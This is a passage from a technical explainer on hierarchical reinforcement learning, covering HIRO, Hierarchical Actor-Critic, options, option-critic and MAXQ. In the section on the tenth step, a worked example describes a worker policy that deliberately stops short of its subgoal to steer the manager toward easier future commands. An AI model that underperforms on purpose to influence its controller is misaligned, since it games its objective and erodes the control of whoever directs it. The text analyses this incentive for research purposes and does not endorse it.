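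If the worker were still as inaccurate as before, it would again take steps of 0.2 when given the goal +5. The original label would score highest and could be kept. The manager therefore learns how the current worker behaves, including its faults.

Nachum and colleagues also tried keeping the original subgoals and weighting each record by how much more or less likely its actions had become. This gives the right answer on average, but the weight is a product of ten ratios and varies so much that the method didn't work well in practice.

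Relabelling is only approximate. Wang, Tang and colleagues describe the problem in *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023). If the current worker's first action differs from the recorded one, the worker may never reach the second recorded state, and the mismatch grows over the ten steps. They use a learned model of the environment to estimate which states the current worker would visit instead. They also found that relabelling can produce subgoals unlike any the manager has issued, so they move each stored subgoal only part of the way towards its replacement.

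### Four tasks for the ant

In Ant Gather, the ant earns 1 for each apple it collects and loses 1 for each bomb. The other three tasks give a reward at every step equal to the negative distance to a target location. To reach the target, the ant must walk round a U-shaped corridor in Ant Maze, move a block out of the way in Ant Push, and push a block into a chasm and walk across it in Ant Fall. An attempt at any of these three tasks counts as a success if the ant is within 5 units of the target at the last step. Each episode lasts 500 steps, or 50 seconds of simulated time.

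Nachum and colleagues had no official code for FeUdal Networks, so they built its main ideas into HIRO, first one at a time and then together. They also tested SNN4HRL, which trains a set of skills in advance and then freezes them, and VIME, a flat agent with an exploration bonus. The table gives the best policy's average score on Ant Gather and success rate on the other tasks within 10 million steps, with the reported spread.

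| System | Ant Gather | Ant Maze | Ant Push | Ant Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIRO | 3.02 ± 1.49 | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 0.92 ± 0.04 | 0.66 ± 0.07 |
| HIRO with a learned goal space | 0.03 ± 0.01 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| HIRO with FeUdal-style manager training | 0.41 ± 0.06 | 0.0 | 0.56 ± 0.39 | 0.01 ± 0.02 |
| HIRO with a directional reward | 0.85 ± 1.17 | 0.16 ± 0.33 | 0.06 ± 0.17 | 0.07 ± 0.22 |
| All three FeUdal changes | 0.01 ± 0.01 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
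| SNN4HRL | 1.92 ± 0.52 | 0.0 | 0.02 ± 0.01 | 0.0 |
| VIME | 1.42 ± 0.90 | 0.0 | 0.02 ± 0.02 | 0.0 |

The learned goal space hurt performance most. The worker's reward depends on that space, which is still changing early in training, so the worker has no stable signal to learn from at the start. But the comparison favours HIRO, because the ant's observations already include its coordinates, whereas FeUdal Networks worked from screen images. Nachum and colleagues also didn't count the worker's share of the task reward among the main ideas of FeUdal Networks, so the table doesn't compare a worker that receives none of the task reward with one that receives a share.

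HIRO was also compared with four variants of itself. One of them, a single flat policy, made almost no progress. *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* later traced most of the gap between flat and hierarchical policies to exploration. HIRO without relabelling did surprisingly well on the easier tasks, but relabelling clearly helped on Ant Push and Ant Fall.

In the third variant, the worker also learned from copies of its records in which random subgoals replaced the original ones. It learned faster at first but soon levelled off. Nachum and colleagues suspect that the worker was trying to learn almost every conceivable subgoal, rather than only those the manager needed. Dayan and Hinton had pointed out a similar inefficiency in their maze. The fourth variant, with a frozen worker, is more informative about separation, and Ant Push helps to explain its results.

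### The detour in Ant Push

In Ant Push, the ant starts at coordinates (0, 0) and the target is straight ahead at (0, 19). A movable block stands between them at (0, 8). If the ant walks forward, the distance to the target falls from 19 to about 11, so the ant's reward improves. But the ant also pushes the block into the target's chamber, and the block then shuts the ant out.

To succeed, the ant must first walk left to about (−8, 0), where it is 20.6 units from the target and its reward is lower than at the start. It then walks forward to (−8, 8), pushes the block to the right, and enters the chamber through the gap. This detour gives lower rewards than the greedy route early on but higher rewards for the rest of the episode.

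The manager is well placed to learn this because, like the parcel robot's manager, it discounts once per decision. With γ = 0.99, a reward 300 steps away keeps a weight of about 0.74.

The worker's reward depends only on the ant's own position and posture, not on the block. When the manager sets a subgoal to the right of the ant, walking right earns the worker more reward and also pushes the block out of the path. HIRO's 92 per cent success rate on Ant Push is good evidence that a two-level system can carry out a plan whose purpose plays no part in the worker's reward.

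### A worker trained in advance and then frozen

HIRO's worker could still learn a lot about a task from the subgoals it trained on. Once the manager has learned the detour, it repeatedly sends the worker to the left of the block and then into the block's side, so the worker practises those movements.

The frozen-worker variant removed this influence. Nachum and colleagues trained the worker for 2 million steps on random subgoals, stopped its learning, and then trained the manager alone. This also solves the problem of stale records, since the worker no longer changes. The frozen worker is more predictable for the manager, too, because it doesn't add random exploration to its actions.

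On Ant Gather, HIRO with a frozen worker performed significantly better than ordinary HIRO. The ground is much the same everywhere and the apples and bombs are in new places each time, so a general ability to walk to the manager's goals is enough. Nachum and colleagues took this improvement as a sign that a better correction than their relabelling was possible.

On the harder navigation tasks, the frozen worker did worse than one that kept learning. "Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning" attributes this to different stages of the tasks needing different movements. A worker that is still learning can adapt when the manager first brings it to a new part of the environment, while a frozen worker is limited to what it learned from random subgoals.

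SNN4HRL shows a similar pattern. With its six frozen skills, it did fairly well on Ant Gather but failed almost completely on the other three tasks, despite training for 40 million steps in total. It also differs from HIRO in its learning algorithm and in the commands its manager gives, so freezing the skills may not be the main reason it failed.

A worker that never learns from the manager's subgoals is about as separate from the task as a worker can be. In these experiments, this separation helped when the task needed one general skill but hurt performance when it needed specialised ones. However, the worker in this variant both practised on random subgoals and stopped learning afterwards, so either change could have caused the harm. Freezing a worker after it had practised with a trained manager would show which one did.

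### What happens at the tenth step

Hiding the task reward limits what the worker learns to value, but it doesn't limit how far ahead the worker's values reach. HIRO trains the worker's value function by bootstrapping, with this target for each recorded step:

rₜ + γ · Q(sₜ₊₁, gₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁)

Q is the worker's estimate of its discounted future reward, and aₜ₊₁ is the action it would take next. This rule also counts rewards after the tenth step, when the subgoal expires. According to the paper's appendix, γ is 0.99 for both levels, which gives the worker an effective horizon of 100 steps, or ten seconds, while a subgoal lasts one second. When the manager issues a subgoal, about 90 per cent (0.99¹⁰) of the total weight in the worker's return falls on rewards that come after that subgoal expires.

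Those later rewards depend on which subgoal the system stores as gₜ₊₁ at the boundary, when the manager is about to choose a new one. Suppose the parcel robot's worker is on its last step and can either reach its target or stop one metre short. Stopping short would lower its intrinsic reward by 1. Suppose it would also lead the manager to choose an easier next subgoal, so that the worker is half a metre closer to its target than it would otherwise be on each of the next ten steps.

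If learning is cut off at the boundary, only the loss of 1 from stopping short counts, so the worker learns to reach the target. The same happens if the system stores the old subgoal, because the worker learns as though that target would stay in force, and stopping short has no later benefit. But if the system stores the manager's new subgoal, the easier stretch is worth about 4.7 after discounting, so the worker learns to stop short. It is still rewarded only for following the manager's commands, but it now has a reason to influence the next one.

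The HIRO paper describes the harmless version, in which the stored next subgoal is the old subgoal, adjusted for the ant's movement by the goal transition function. The worker's horizon is then about a hundred steps, but it covers an imagined future in which the manager never chooses a new subgoal. In the released program, TensorFlow's *research/efficient-hrl/agent.py* (2018), the worker's reward likewise depends on the current subgoal, and the program moves on to the next subgoal only after calculating that reward.

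The experiments in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, which build on the released code, suggest that the new subgoal did enter the worker's training in practice. The researchers varied how often the manager issued subgoals and wanted to keep this from also affecting the worker's learning, so they replaced the next subgoal in each of the worker's records with the current one. The worker then trained as if its subgoal never changed. This replacement would have been unnecessary if the records had already carried the old subgoal across the boundary.

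The replacement had a negligible effect on performance with the default settings, so HIRO's success on these tasks doesn't seem to depend on a worker that anticipates the manager's later commands. That is encouraging for separation, but a small effect is not very surprising, because with ten-step subgoals only about one record in ten crosses a boundary. The discount factor also stayed at 0.99, so the worker still valued rewards far beyond the tenth step, and the experiment didn't test a worker whose horizon ends there.

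*Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* does define such a worker, at least in theory. Its objective is a sum over exactly c steps:

maximise −Σ γᵏ⁻¹ · D(f(sₜ₊ₖ), g), for k = 1, …, c

Here f maps a state into the space of subgoals, and D measures distance. The paper then proves that a hierarchy of this general kind can come close to the best possible policy if, for every way of behaving over c steps, the manager has some subgoal that leads the worker through nearly the same states.

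In the proof, a mismatch in the last state of the stretch has a weight of 1/(1−γ), or 100 for γ = 0.99, while a mismatch in any earlier state has a weight of 1. The last state has more weight because everything later starts from it. The paper's revised objective for the worker uses the same weights. The worker's horizon is still only c steps, but its objective reflects how much the last state matters to the rest of the task.

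The guarantee is loose. With γ = 0.99 and ten-step subgoals, an average mismatch of 0.01 allows a loss of up to about 21 times the largest single reward, while the return can't exceed 100 times that reward. The released code also leaves out the revised objective. The GitHub notes list the changes to the worker's discounting among the omissions, with the comment that performance "should not change significantly".

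### Hierarchical Actor-Critic's explicit limit

*Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (Levy, Platt and colleagues, 2017) introduced Hierarchical Actor-Critic (HAC) at about the same time as HIRO. The worker's horizon has a more definite end in HAC. Each level gives the level below a state to reach and at most H actions to reach it. Control returns when the lower level reaches the subgoal or runs out of actions. The worker receives −1 for every action that doesn't reach the subgoal and 0 for the one that does.

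HAC limits the worker's horizon in two ways. First, when the worker reaches its subgoal, the system sets the discount factor for that step to 0, so nothing that happens afterwards affects the value of getting there. If the worker misses, the discount factor keeps its ordinary value and bootstrapping continues towards the same subgoal. Second, the system confines every value estimate to the range from −H to 0. With H = 10, subgoals 50 and 500 steps away can't have values below −10, so the worker has little basis for telling them apart. Levy and colleagues think this helps, because the worker doesn't have to learn precise values for places far outside its reach.

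HIRO and HAC also handle the changing worker differently. When the manager sets a subgoal of +5 and the worker moves +2, HAC always rewrites the recorded subgoal as +2. The manager therefore learns as if its worker always reached the subgoal. Levy and colleagues argue that this lets both levels learn at once, whereas HIRO's manager may have to wait until its worker becomes competent. Wang and colleagues object that the rewritten subgoal fits the worker as it was when the record was made, and the current worker may behave quite differently.

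With this rewriting alone, the manager's records contain only subgoals that the worker reached, so the manager never learns that a distant subgoal is out of range. HAC therefore tests the subgoal in about 30 per cent of cases. The lower levels act without exploration noise, and the manager receives a penalty of −H if they miss. Without these tests, the manager learned to set unrealistic subgoals. Performance also fell when the system penalised every miss, including those caused by noise, probably because the manager then set subgoals that were too close.

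This may also explain one of the weak results in HIRO's table. The variant with FeUdal-style manager training replaced each old subgoal with something close to what the worker had achieved, much as HAC does, but it lacked tests to teach the manager which subgoals were too ambitious.

HAC's three-level agents used H = 10 in the simulated robot tasks. The bottom level takes up to ten actions for each subgoal, the middle level sets up to ten subgoals for each one it receives, and the top level sets up to ten for the task's goal. The agent can therefore act for up to 1,000 steps, although no level has to learn a sequence of more than ten decisions. These agents beat two-level agents in every task, and two-level agents beat flat ones. The top level still has to predict which intermediate states will help the agent reach a distant goal, but it can do so in a few large steps.

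Levy and colleagues also compared a two-level HAC agent with HIRO on balancing a pendulum, reaching with a robot arm and moving an ant to a target. HAC did significantly better on all three. The tasks gave a signal only on success, which suits HAC because, unlike HIRO, it also learns by treating a state it reached as if it had been the goal. The two systems differ in too many ways to attribute the result to the worker's shorter horizon, but the result shows that a tightly limited worker can be part of a capable agent.

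These simplifications limit HAC to a narrower range of tasks. The manager's records are written as if the worker were perfect. The exact route such a worker would take is unknown, so the manager's reward can depend only on the state reached and the final goal. This rules out tasks like Ant Gather, where the ant picks up apples and bombs along the way.

The time a HAC worker takes to reach a subgoal also changes as the worker improves, which is another source of instability for the manager. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Timed Subgoals*, the manager chooses both the subgoal and when the worker should reach it, so the manager controls how long each subgoal lasts.

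Wang and colleagues took the opposite approach and trained the worker partly on the manager's estimate of long-range task reward. Their system predicts the state that the worker's next action will lead to, uses the manager's value function to estimate how good that state is for the whole task, and adjusts the worker's policy to favour better states. The worker's intrinsic reward still depends only on the distance to its subgoal. They wanted to keep the worker from getting stuck in places that look good only locally. The method made performance more stable in two maze tasks, although too much weight on the manager's values could restrict the worker's exploration.

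## Options, whose sub-policies may be trained on a subgoal or on the task itself

The workers in HIRO and HAC learn from how close they get to a subgoal. An option is a more general kind of worker, a sub-policy with rules for where it may start and when it stops. The definition specifies how a manager hands over control and gets it back, but not what the worker learns from. Some options never receive the task reward, while others learn only from it and are as far-sighted as a flat agent.

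### A start set, a policy and a stopping rule

*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) defines an option by three components. The start set contains the states in which the manager may choose the option. The policy picks actions while the option runs. The stopping rule β gives the probability that the option ends in each state the agent enters. In the paper's example, an option for opening a door is available only where there is a door, its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and it stops once the door is open.

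An ordinary action counts as an option that always stops after one step, so a manager can choose between single actions and longer behaviours in the same way. The stopping rule may depend on how long the option has been running, so HIRO's ten-step subgoals fit the definition, and each subgoal the manager could set is a separate option.

With options, the manager's decisions last for varying numbers of steps. Sutton and colleagues show that a fixed set of options turns an ordinary reinforcement learning problem into a semi-Markov decision process. In such a process, the reward, the next state and the time taken depend only on the current state and the option chosen there. The manager can then treat each option as a sealed unit and learn its value by a version of Q-learning:

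Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α · [r + γᵏ · max Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o)]

Here option o started in state s and stopped k steps later in state s′, and r is the discounted reward collected on the way. The maximum is over the options available in s′, and the step size α sets how far each update moves the estimate.

Suppose γ is 0.9, α is 0.5, and a delivery robot's option "go to the lift" has an estimated value of 5. The option takes five steps and earns a reward of 2 on the third, which is worth 2 × 0.9² = 1.62. The best option at the lift has a value of 10, which is discounted to 10 × 0.9⁵ = 5.90. The target is 7.52, and the estimate moves halfway there, to 6.26. If the robot had taken ten steps to reach the lift, the target would have been only 5.11, so the option is worth less when it takes longer.

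Because γ is raised to the power k, the manager discounts future rewards exactly as a flat agent does. With γ = 0.99, a reward 300 steps away has a weight of 0.05, compared with 0.74 under HIRO, which discounts once per manager decision. Options shorten the manager's chain of bootstrapped estimates without extending its horizon.

Sutton and colleagues illustrated the benefit with a grid of four rooms joined by doorways. They supplied eight options, each of which takes the agent to one of a room's doorways. With the goal in a doorway, two rounds of planning with these options gave every square a useful value, while two rounds with single steps reached only the squares within two steps of the goal. When they moved the goal to the middle of a room, the doorway options could reach it only by accident, so the planner needed single steps as well. Klissarov and colleagues give a similar example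 of a robot whose ready-made skill for opening doors fails on a stuck door that needs an unusual push and jiggle.

### Why interruption does no harm

A manager that treats options as indivisible has to let each one finish. If it has learned the option values Q(s, o), it can instead decide at every step whether to continue. It compares Q(s, o), the value of continuing the current option o in state s, with V(s), the value of choosing again in that state. If Q(s, o) is 6 and V(s) is 7, the manager can switch to another option.

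Sutton and colleagues prove that this never lowers the return from any state, and that it raises the return wherever an interruption might occur. Suppose the agent interrupts once and then goes back to its original policy, which chooses options and lets them finish. Nothing changes before the interruption, and at that moment the agent exchanges an expected return of 6 for one of 7, so a single interruption can't lower the return. The agent is then following its original policy again, so the same argument applies to every later interruption. The proof assumes that the values are correct for the original policy. An agent with poor estimates could abandon a good option for a worse one.

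In one of their examples, an agent crosses an open space using seven options, each of which heads straight for a landmark. Running every option to its end takes 600 steps. Interrupting them lets the agent cut the corners and arrive in 474 steps, while the best possible route takes 425. The improvement is proportionally larger when the options bring a moving mass to a complete halt. The journey takes over 200 steps if the mass stops at a halfway point, but 121 if the agent interrupts the first option before the halt.

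With interruption, the agent consults long-range values at every step instead of only when an option ends, though each option's policy still aims only for the next landmark. In the extreme case, the agent switches to the highest-valued option after every step. Sutton and colleagues point out that the options are still useful then, because they made the values quicker to compute.

### What stands at the end of an option

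None of this depends on how the options' policies came about. Sutton and colleagues suggest one way to train them, which is to assign a subgoal value g to each state where an option can stop. The option then learns to maximise the rewards it collects on the way plus the discounted value of g at the end. On its last step, its learning target is

r + γ · g(s′)

and nothing that happens later has any effect. For a doorway option, they set g to 1 at the intended doorway and 0 at the other exit. All other rewards in that experiment were zero, so the option learned only to reach its doorway, much like a feudal worker. In a task with rewards along the corridors, the same formula would give the option some task reward too. They assumed that someone supplies the subgoals and left open where these come from.

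The number g determines how far-sighted the option is. If designers choose g without regard to the task, the option doesn't learn to account for what happens after it ends. If they set g(s′) to V(s′), the manager's estimate of all future task reward, the option learns to stop in whichever state is best for the whole task.

Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016), in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, in effect take the second course. Designers of option-critic specify how many options there should be, but no subgoals or extra rewards. The options' policies and stopping rules then learn together with the manager, all from the return on the task. The gradient for the options' policies is

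Σ μ(s, o) · Σ [∂π(a | s, o)/∂θ] · Q_U(s, o, a)

where the first sum runs over states and options and the second over actions. The parameters of the policies are θ, and μ weights each pair of state and option by how often and how soon the agent encounters it. Q_U is the value of taking action a while option o is running:

Q_U(s, o, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · U(o, s′)

U(o, s′) = (1 − β(s′)) · Q(s′, o) + **β(s′) · V(s′)**

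P is the probability of each next state. The term in bold is the value of what follows once the option stops. Suppose the agent is one step from each of two doors, and the option always stops at a door (β = 1). Neither step earns a reward, but V is 10 at the left door and 2 at the right. With γ = 0.9, the two actions are worth 9 and 1.8, so the gradient favours the left door because of rewards the agent will earn later under other options.

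An option in this system isn't myopic, because with γ = 0.99 it has an effective horizon of 100 steps even if it runs for only three. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) notes that the task reward directly influences only the critic, which estimates the values and supplies the gradients for the options. But those values cover the whole task. Bacon and colleagues contrast this with subgoal methods, in which an option optimises its own reward regardless of the effect on the overall objective.

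The stopping rules have a gradient too:

−Σ μ(s′, o) · [∂β(s′)/∂ϑ] · A(s′, o), with A(s′, o) = Q(s′, o) − V(s′)

Here ϑ is the parameters of the stopping rules, and A is the advantage of continuing the current option over choosing again. When A is negative, the update makes the option more likely to stop, so the update acts as a gradual, learned form of interruption.

The system learned about as fast as flat agents in the four rooms. When Bacon and colleagues moved the goal after 1,000 episodes, it recovered faster than two flat agents. Its options tended to stop near the doorways, although nobody had marked these as subgoals. In Seaquest, an agent with two options used one to swim up and the other to swim down. The task reward alone can therefore produce some division of labour, but the division often doesn't last.

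### Two ways for learned options to collapse

Bacon and colleagues noticed that their options became shorter during training. Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) found in *When Waiting is not an Option* that, without a countermeasure, the termination probability soon rose to 100 per cent on Atari games, so each option lasted a single step. *Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic* (2020) also describes the opposite failure, in which one option learns to solve the entire task and dominates the rest.

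The task objective doesn't rule out either outcome, because it measures only the return. Suppose one parcel robot uses a separate option for each corridor, a second switches options at every step, and a third uses one option for the whole journey. If all three take the same route, they earn the same return. The second robot is effectively a flat agent whose manager makes every decision, and the third is effectively a flat agent whose single worker does. Single actions are enough to express the best policy for any such task, so longer options can't raise the highest achievable return. They can only make a good policy easier to find, which the return of the finished policy doesn't measure.

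The stopping gradient also pushes towards constant switching. If V is the value of the best available option, no option can be worth more than V, so the advantage A is never positive. Suppose two options are worth 10 and 9.9 in some state. Whenever the agent arrives with the worse one running, the update raises that option's probability of stopping there. If the other option's estimate later becomes the lower one, its stopping probability rises too, and no update lowers either probability.

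This gradient approaches a rule that stops the current option unless continuing is strictly better. *When Do Options Help?* (Liu and Jing, 2026) proves that this rule is identical to stopping at every step when the manager and the stopping test use the same values. If the manager favours uncertain options to explore but the stopping test doesn't, the rule can keep the current option running when the manager would have tried another. In the worst case, the resulting loss grows in proportion to the length of training, whereas an agent that stops at every step loses much less. The interruption theorem still holds, because it concerns an agent that already has correct values and no longer needs to explore.

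Domination by one option has a different cause. According to *Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic*, the termination gradient quickly suppresses an option that currently looks worse, before the agent has explored it properly. The suppressed option then seldom runs and gets little practice, so another option's early lead can become permanent.

Option-critic's best-known result is that agents in the four-rooms task do better with more options, which many researchers took as evidence that longer behaviours are valuable. Liu and Jing tested this interpretation by forcing every option to stop after one step, and almost all of the improvement remained. In a version of the task with a reward of −1 per step, agents with one, two, four and eight one-step options took an average of 963, 822, 384 and 123 steps to reach the goal. With learned stopping rules, the averages were 963, 821, 377 and 117.

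Liu and Jing trace the improvement to a fault in how the options learned. The original settings made each option's policy nearly deterministic after one or two updates, so in many states it kept choosing the first action that looked good and never tried the others. In one set of tests, a typical option had settled on a wrong action in about three fifths of all states. Adding options didn't reduce that figure, but it cut the share of states in which every option was wrong from 59 per cent to 4 per cent. When Liu and Jing let the options take random actions 10 per cent of the time during the second half of training, an agent with one option improved from 307 steps to 55 in the original version of the task. With eight options, the same change slightly worsened the result, from 56 steps to 60.

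All the precise measurements come from one small grid. In versions with neural networks and continuous movement, more exploration again let a single option do well, but the effect of learned stopping varied too much between runs to show a clear direction. Still, the four-rooms result is no longer good evidence that option-critic benefits from behaviours that last.

### Charging for each decision

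If the task gives an agent no reason to stay with an option, designers can add one. Harb and colleagues subtract a deliberation cost η from the reward each time an option stops. They argue that choosing an option takes computation while continuing with it takes almost none, so a good set of options should let an agent decide less often.

Longer options spread the cost over more steps. With η = 0.02 and γ = 0.99, an option that always stops after one step incurs a cost of 0.02 per step. One that continues with a probability of 90 per cent has an expected discounted length of 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.9), or about 9.2 steps, so its cost averages about 0.002 per step. In the stopping gradient, the cost changes A to A + η. An option therefore becomes less likely to stop when the best alternative is 0.01 better, because −0.01 + 0.02 is positive, but still becomes more likely to stop when the alternative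 is 0.05 better. Bacon and colleagues had already used a margin of 0.01 in this way on Atari.

The cost can have its own discount factor, λ. With λ = 0, the stopping rules reflect only the cost of the current switch, while with λ = γ they also include the cost of later switches. An agent can therefore plan far ahead on the task while giving little or no weight to future switching costs. Harb and colleagues warn that such an agent may refuse a switch now that would have saved it several later.

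On the Atari game Amidar, a deliberation cost made agents keep their options for long stretches and switch mainly at intersections. The best of nine cost settings raised the score from 512 to 880 on Amidar, from 1,950 to 8,700 on Asterix, from 2,625 to 20,100 on Hero, and from 395 to 430 on Breakout. But the best setting differed between games, and one setting scored 0 on Hero. A comparable flat agent had scored 552 on Breakout and 28,766 on Hero, though under different test conditions, so the hierarchy was not clearly better than having none.

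A fixed cost is also hard to set, because its effect depends on the size of the values it is weighed against. *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (Ammoura, Kayal and Daher, 2026) learns a cost for each state and option. The paper shows that maximising the return can't produce a useful cost, because a cost only subtracts from the return, so the best cost is zero. The system instead fits the cost to a separate target, the amount by which the current option's value exceeds that of the best alternative. If the current option is worth 10 and the best alternative 7, the target is 3. If another option is at least as good as the current one, the target is 0.

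They compared this method with earlier ones in the four-rooms environment, using ten training runs per method. In one of the earlier methods, the penalty for stopping an option shrinks the longer the option has run.

| Method | Steps to the goal | Average length of an option | Switches to a different option |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cost | 26.6 | 1.5 | 7.4 |
| Fixed cost of 0.01 | 30.2 | 2.3 | 5.2 |
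| Cost that falls with duration | 68.7 | 27.3 | 1.0 |
| Cost based on the value gap | 19.1 | 3.0 | 5.0 |

Without a cost, the options shrank almost to single actions. The cost based on duration pushed the agent towards the opposite collapse, in which it barely switched options and took more than twice as many steps to reach the goal. The method of Ammoura and colleagues did best, though its options were still only three steps long. In a task of steering a ball through a maze, it succeeded in 52 per cent of the first ten episodes after the goal moved, compared with 18 per cent for a fixed cost. The results varied widely between runs, and Ammoura and colleagues haven't shown that the cost and the values converge when both are learning.

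Liu and Jing call deliberation costs stopgaps, since they hold the stopping probability down without removing the pressure that raises it. *Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic* changes the objective differently, encouraging the agent to keep exploring options as long as they behave differently from one another. This discourages both a single option taking over and several options becoming duplicates. With all of these additions, the options still learn from the return on the whole task rather than from tasks of their own, so they remain as far-sighted as before.

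### Recent options with rewards of their own

Other recent work does give options their own objectives. In Wayfarer, the Atari agent of Lintunen and Machado, one network learns features of the screen that change slowly as the agent plays, such as which part of a room the character is in. Each feature defines two options, one rewarded for raising the feature's value and the other for lowering it:

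reward = ±[u(later screen) − u(earlier screen)]

where u is the feature. The score plays no part in this reward. A countdown timer also changes slowly, and an option could collect reward simply by waiting for it, so the network also learns to work out from pairs of screens which action the agent took. This steers the features towards things the agent can control.

Wayfarer's options avoid collapsing into single steps because they stop at every step with a fixed probability that training never changes. The task still affects the options indirectly, because the manager's choices determine which screens the agent encounters and therefore which features it learns.

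These options can learn to pursue their own rewards over many steps. In the detective game Private Eye, Lintunen and Machado switched off one option's stopping rule to see what it would do if left running. After 6 per cent of training, the option had learned to guide the character to a gun about 600 correct actions away. In Montezuma's Revenge, options trained only in the first room could climb down ladders and avoid skulls in rooms the agent had never entered. Across ten hard games, the full agent's median score was 2.5 times that of a version without options, although its mean score was only 1.2 times as high.

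Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris (2026) also train options towards subgoals in *Going Beyond State-Reaching*. If a subgoal fixes every aspect of the state, the option applies only in a narrow region, and the agent needs an enormous number of options. A parcel robot, for example, would need one option for reaching the lift with a full battery and another for reaching it with a half-empty battery. The paper's method instead picks out the few features that matter for each subgoal. The resulting options worked in more places and sped up exploration in three games with rare rewards.

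*Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from behaviour that agents have already learned on several tasks and looks for a small set of options that reproduces as much of it as possible. The options learn by imitation, without a subgoal reward or the task reward. They can still have long-range competence, because the behaviour they copy came from training on those tasks.

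## What is lost when each worker optimises only its own subgoal

A worker or option with its own reward can maximise that reward and still leave the agent badly placed for what comes next. A subgoal usually leaves some details open, such as which door to use, and the worker settles them in whatever way earns it the most reward. Designers can reduce the resulting loss by letting the manager give more precise commands, which keeps the worker's objective short-range but gives the manager more to learn. They can also reward the worker according to where it leaves the agent, which brings long-range value into the worker's objective.

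### One room with two exits

Suppose the parcel robot is in a room with two exits and receives a reward of −1 for each step. Exit A is 3 steps away, and the target is 10 steps beyond it. Exit B is 5 steps away, and the target is 4 steps beyond it. The manager's only command here is "leave the room", and the worker's return is minus the number of steps it takes to get out.

The worker leaves by A, because −3 is better than −5, and the whole journey takes 13 steps. Leaving by B would have taken 9. More training wouldn't help, since the worker has already found the quickest way out and the manager has already found the best route from A.

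*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) analysed this kind of loss in a similar two-door room. In MAXQ, a programmer divides a task into subtasks, each with a rule for when it ends. One subtask can call another as a program calls a subroutine, with the calling subtask acting as the manager and the one it calls as the worker.

Dietterich distinguishes two kinds of optimal policy. A policy is recursively optimal if each subtask's policy is the best for that subtask, given the policies of the subtasks below it. It is hierarchically optimal if it earns the highest total reward that the hierarchy allows. In the two-exit room, the 13-step route is recursively optimal, but the 9-step route is hierarchically optimal because the hierarchy allows the worker to leave by B.

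Even a hierarchically optimal policy can be worse than the best flat policy. If the room also had a hatch that led to the target in 7 steps, but the programmer had left "open the hatch" out of the worker's actions, the hierarchy's best route would still take 9 steps.

Dietterich remarks that earlier researchers hadn't noticed the problem with recursive optimality because their subtasks had only one end state. However, the hierarchy in Dayan and Hinton's 1992 maze had already led an agent to take detours.

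### The MAXQ value decomposition

MAXQ splits the value of a choice into two parts:

Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)

Here i is the subtask in control, s is the state, and a is the action or lower subtask i chooses. V(a, s) is the expected reward while a runs. C(i, s, a), the completion function, is the expected reward from the end of a until i is complete. If a is a subtask, V(a, s) splits in the same way, and so on down to single actions.

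In the two-exit room, the top-level subtask is the journey, which calls "leave the room", which calls single steps. For the route through A, the value of the starting position is

−1 (the first step) − 2 (the rest of the way out) − 10 (the rest of the journey) = −13

This value is correct. Dietterich proves that the decomposition can represent the value of any policy that fits the hierarchy, and for the route through B it would give −1 − 4 − 4 = −9. But the worker chooses its steps by comparing only the first two terms, −1 − 2 for A and −1 − 4 for B. The third term belongs to the journey subtask, which has only one command to choose from.

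In MAXQ, the worker for each subtask learns from the rewards that the environment gives while the subtask runs, plus a pseudo-reward, set by the programmer, for the state in which it ends. Even though the worker learns from the task reward, it can reduce the total reward for the whole task if its objective ignores what happens after the subtask ends.

Ignoring what happens after the subgoal is reached gives a worker fewer states to learn about and makes its skill easier to reuse. In Dietterich's main example, a taxi collects and delivers a passenger in a grid of 25 squares. The full problem has 500 states, because the passenger can be in any of five places (including the taxi) and can have any of four destinations. The navigation subtask has only 100, because it depends only on the taxi's position and which of four places it is heading for. The taxi can use the same navigation skill to collect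 the passenger and to deliver them. If the subtask had to account for what happens after the taxi arrives, its values would depend on the rest of the state too.

Dietterich proves that the MAXQ learning algorithm converges to a recursively optimal policy with probability 1. In the experiments, the algorithm learned much faster than flat Q-learning, provided the subtasks ignored irrelevant parts of the state.

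### Naming the exit

The manager can avoid the loss if it has two commands, "leave by A" and "leave by B". It learns that these are worth −3 − 10 = −13 and −5 − 4 = −9, so it chooses B, although the worker's objective still includes only the rewards up to the door.

In MAXQ, programmers can add such commands by giving a subtask a parameter, such as the destination in the taxi's navigation subtask. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) points out that they can limit these parameters to subtasks where the choice of exit matters. In a related approach, Dietterich's own experiments gave a pseudo-reward of 0 to the end states the programmer wanted and a fixed penalty, such as −100, to all others. With that penalty on exit A, the worker would compare −103 with −5 and leave by B.

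However, each extra command gives the manager more to learn. According to *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the amount of data the manager needs is proportional to

|S| · |G| · |Ω| / ((1 − γⁿ)³ · ε²)

where |S|, |G| and |Ω| are the numbers of states, goals and commands, n is the number of steps each command lasts, and ε is the error the designers will accept. Doubling the number of commands doubles the data. Longer commands reduce it, and with γ = 0.99, going from one-step to ten-step commands cuts the requirement by a factor of about 870. But if every possible sequence of ten actions needed its own command, a robot with four actions would need about a million commands. The paper concludes that a hierarchy like this needs more data than a flat agent.

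*Generating Adjacency-Constrained Subgoals in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2020) restricts the manager to subgoals that the worker can reach before the next command, and proves that in deterministic environments this doesn't rule out the best hierarchical policy. The worker also reaches these nearby subgoals more often, so it gets more useful feedback.

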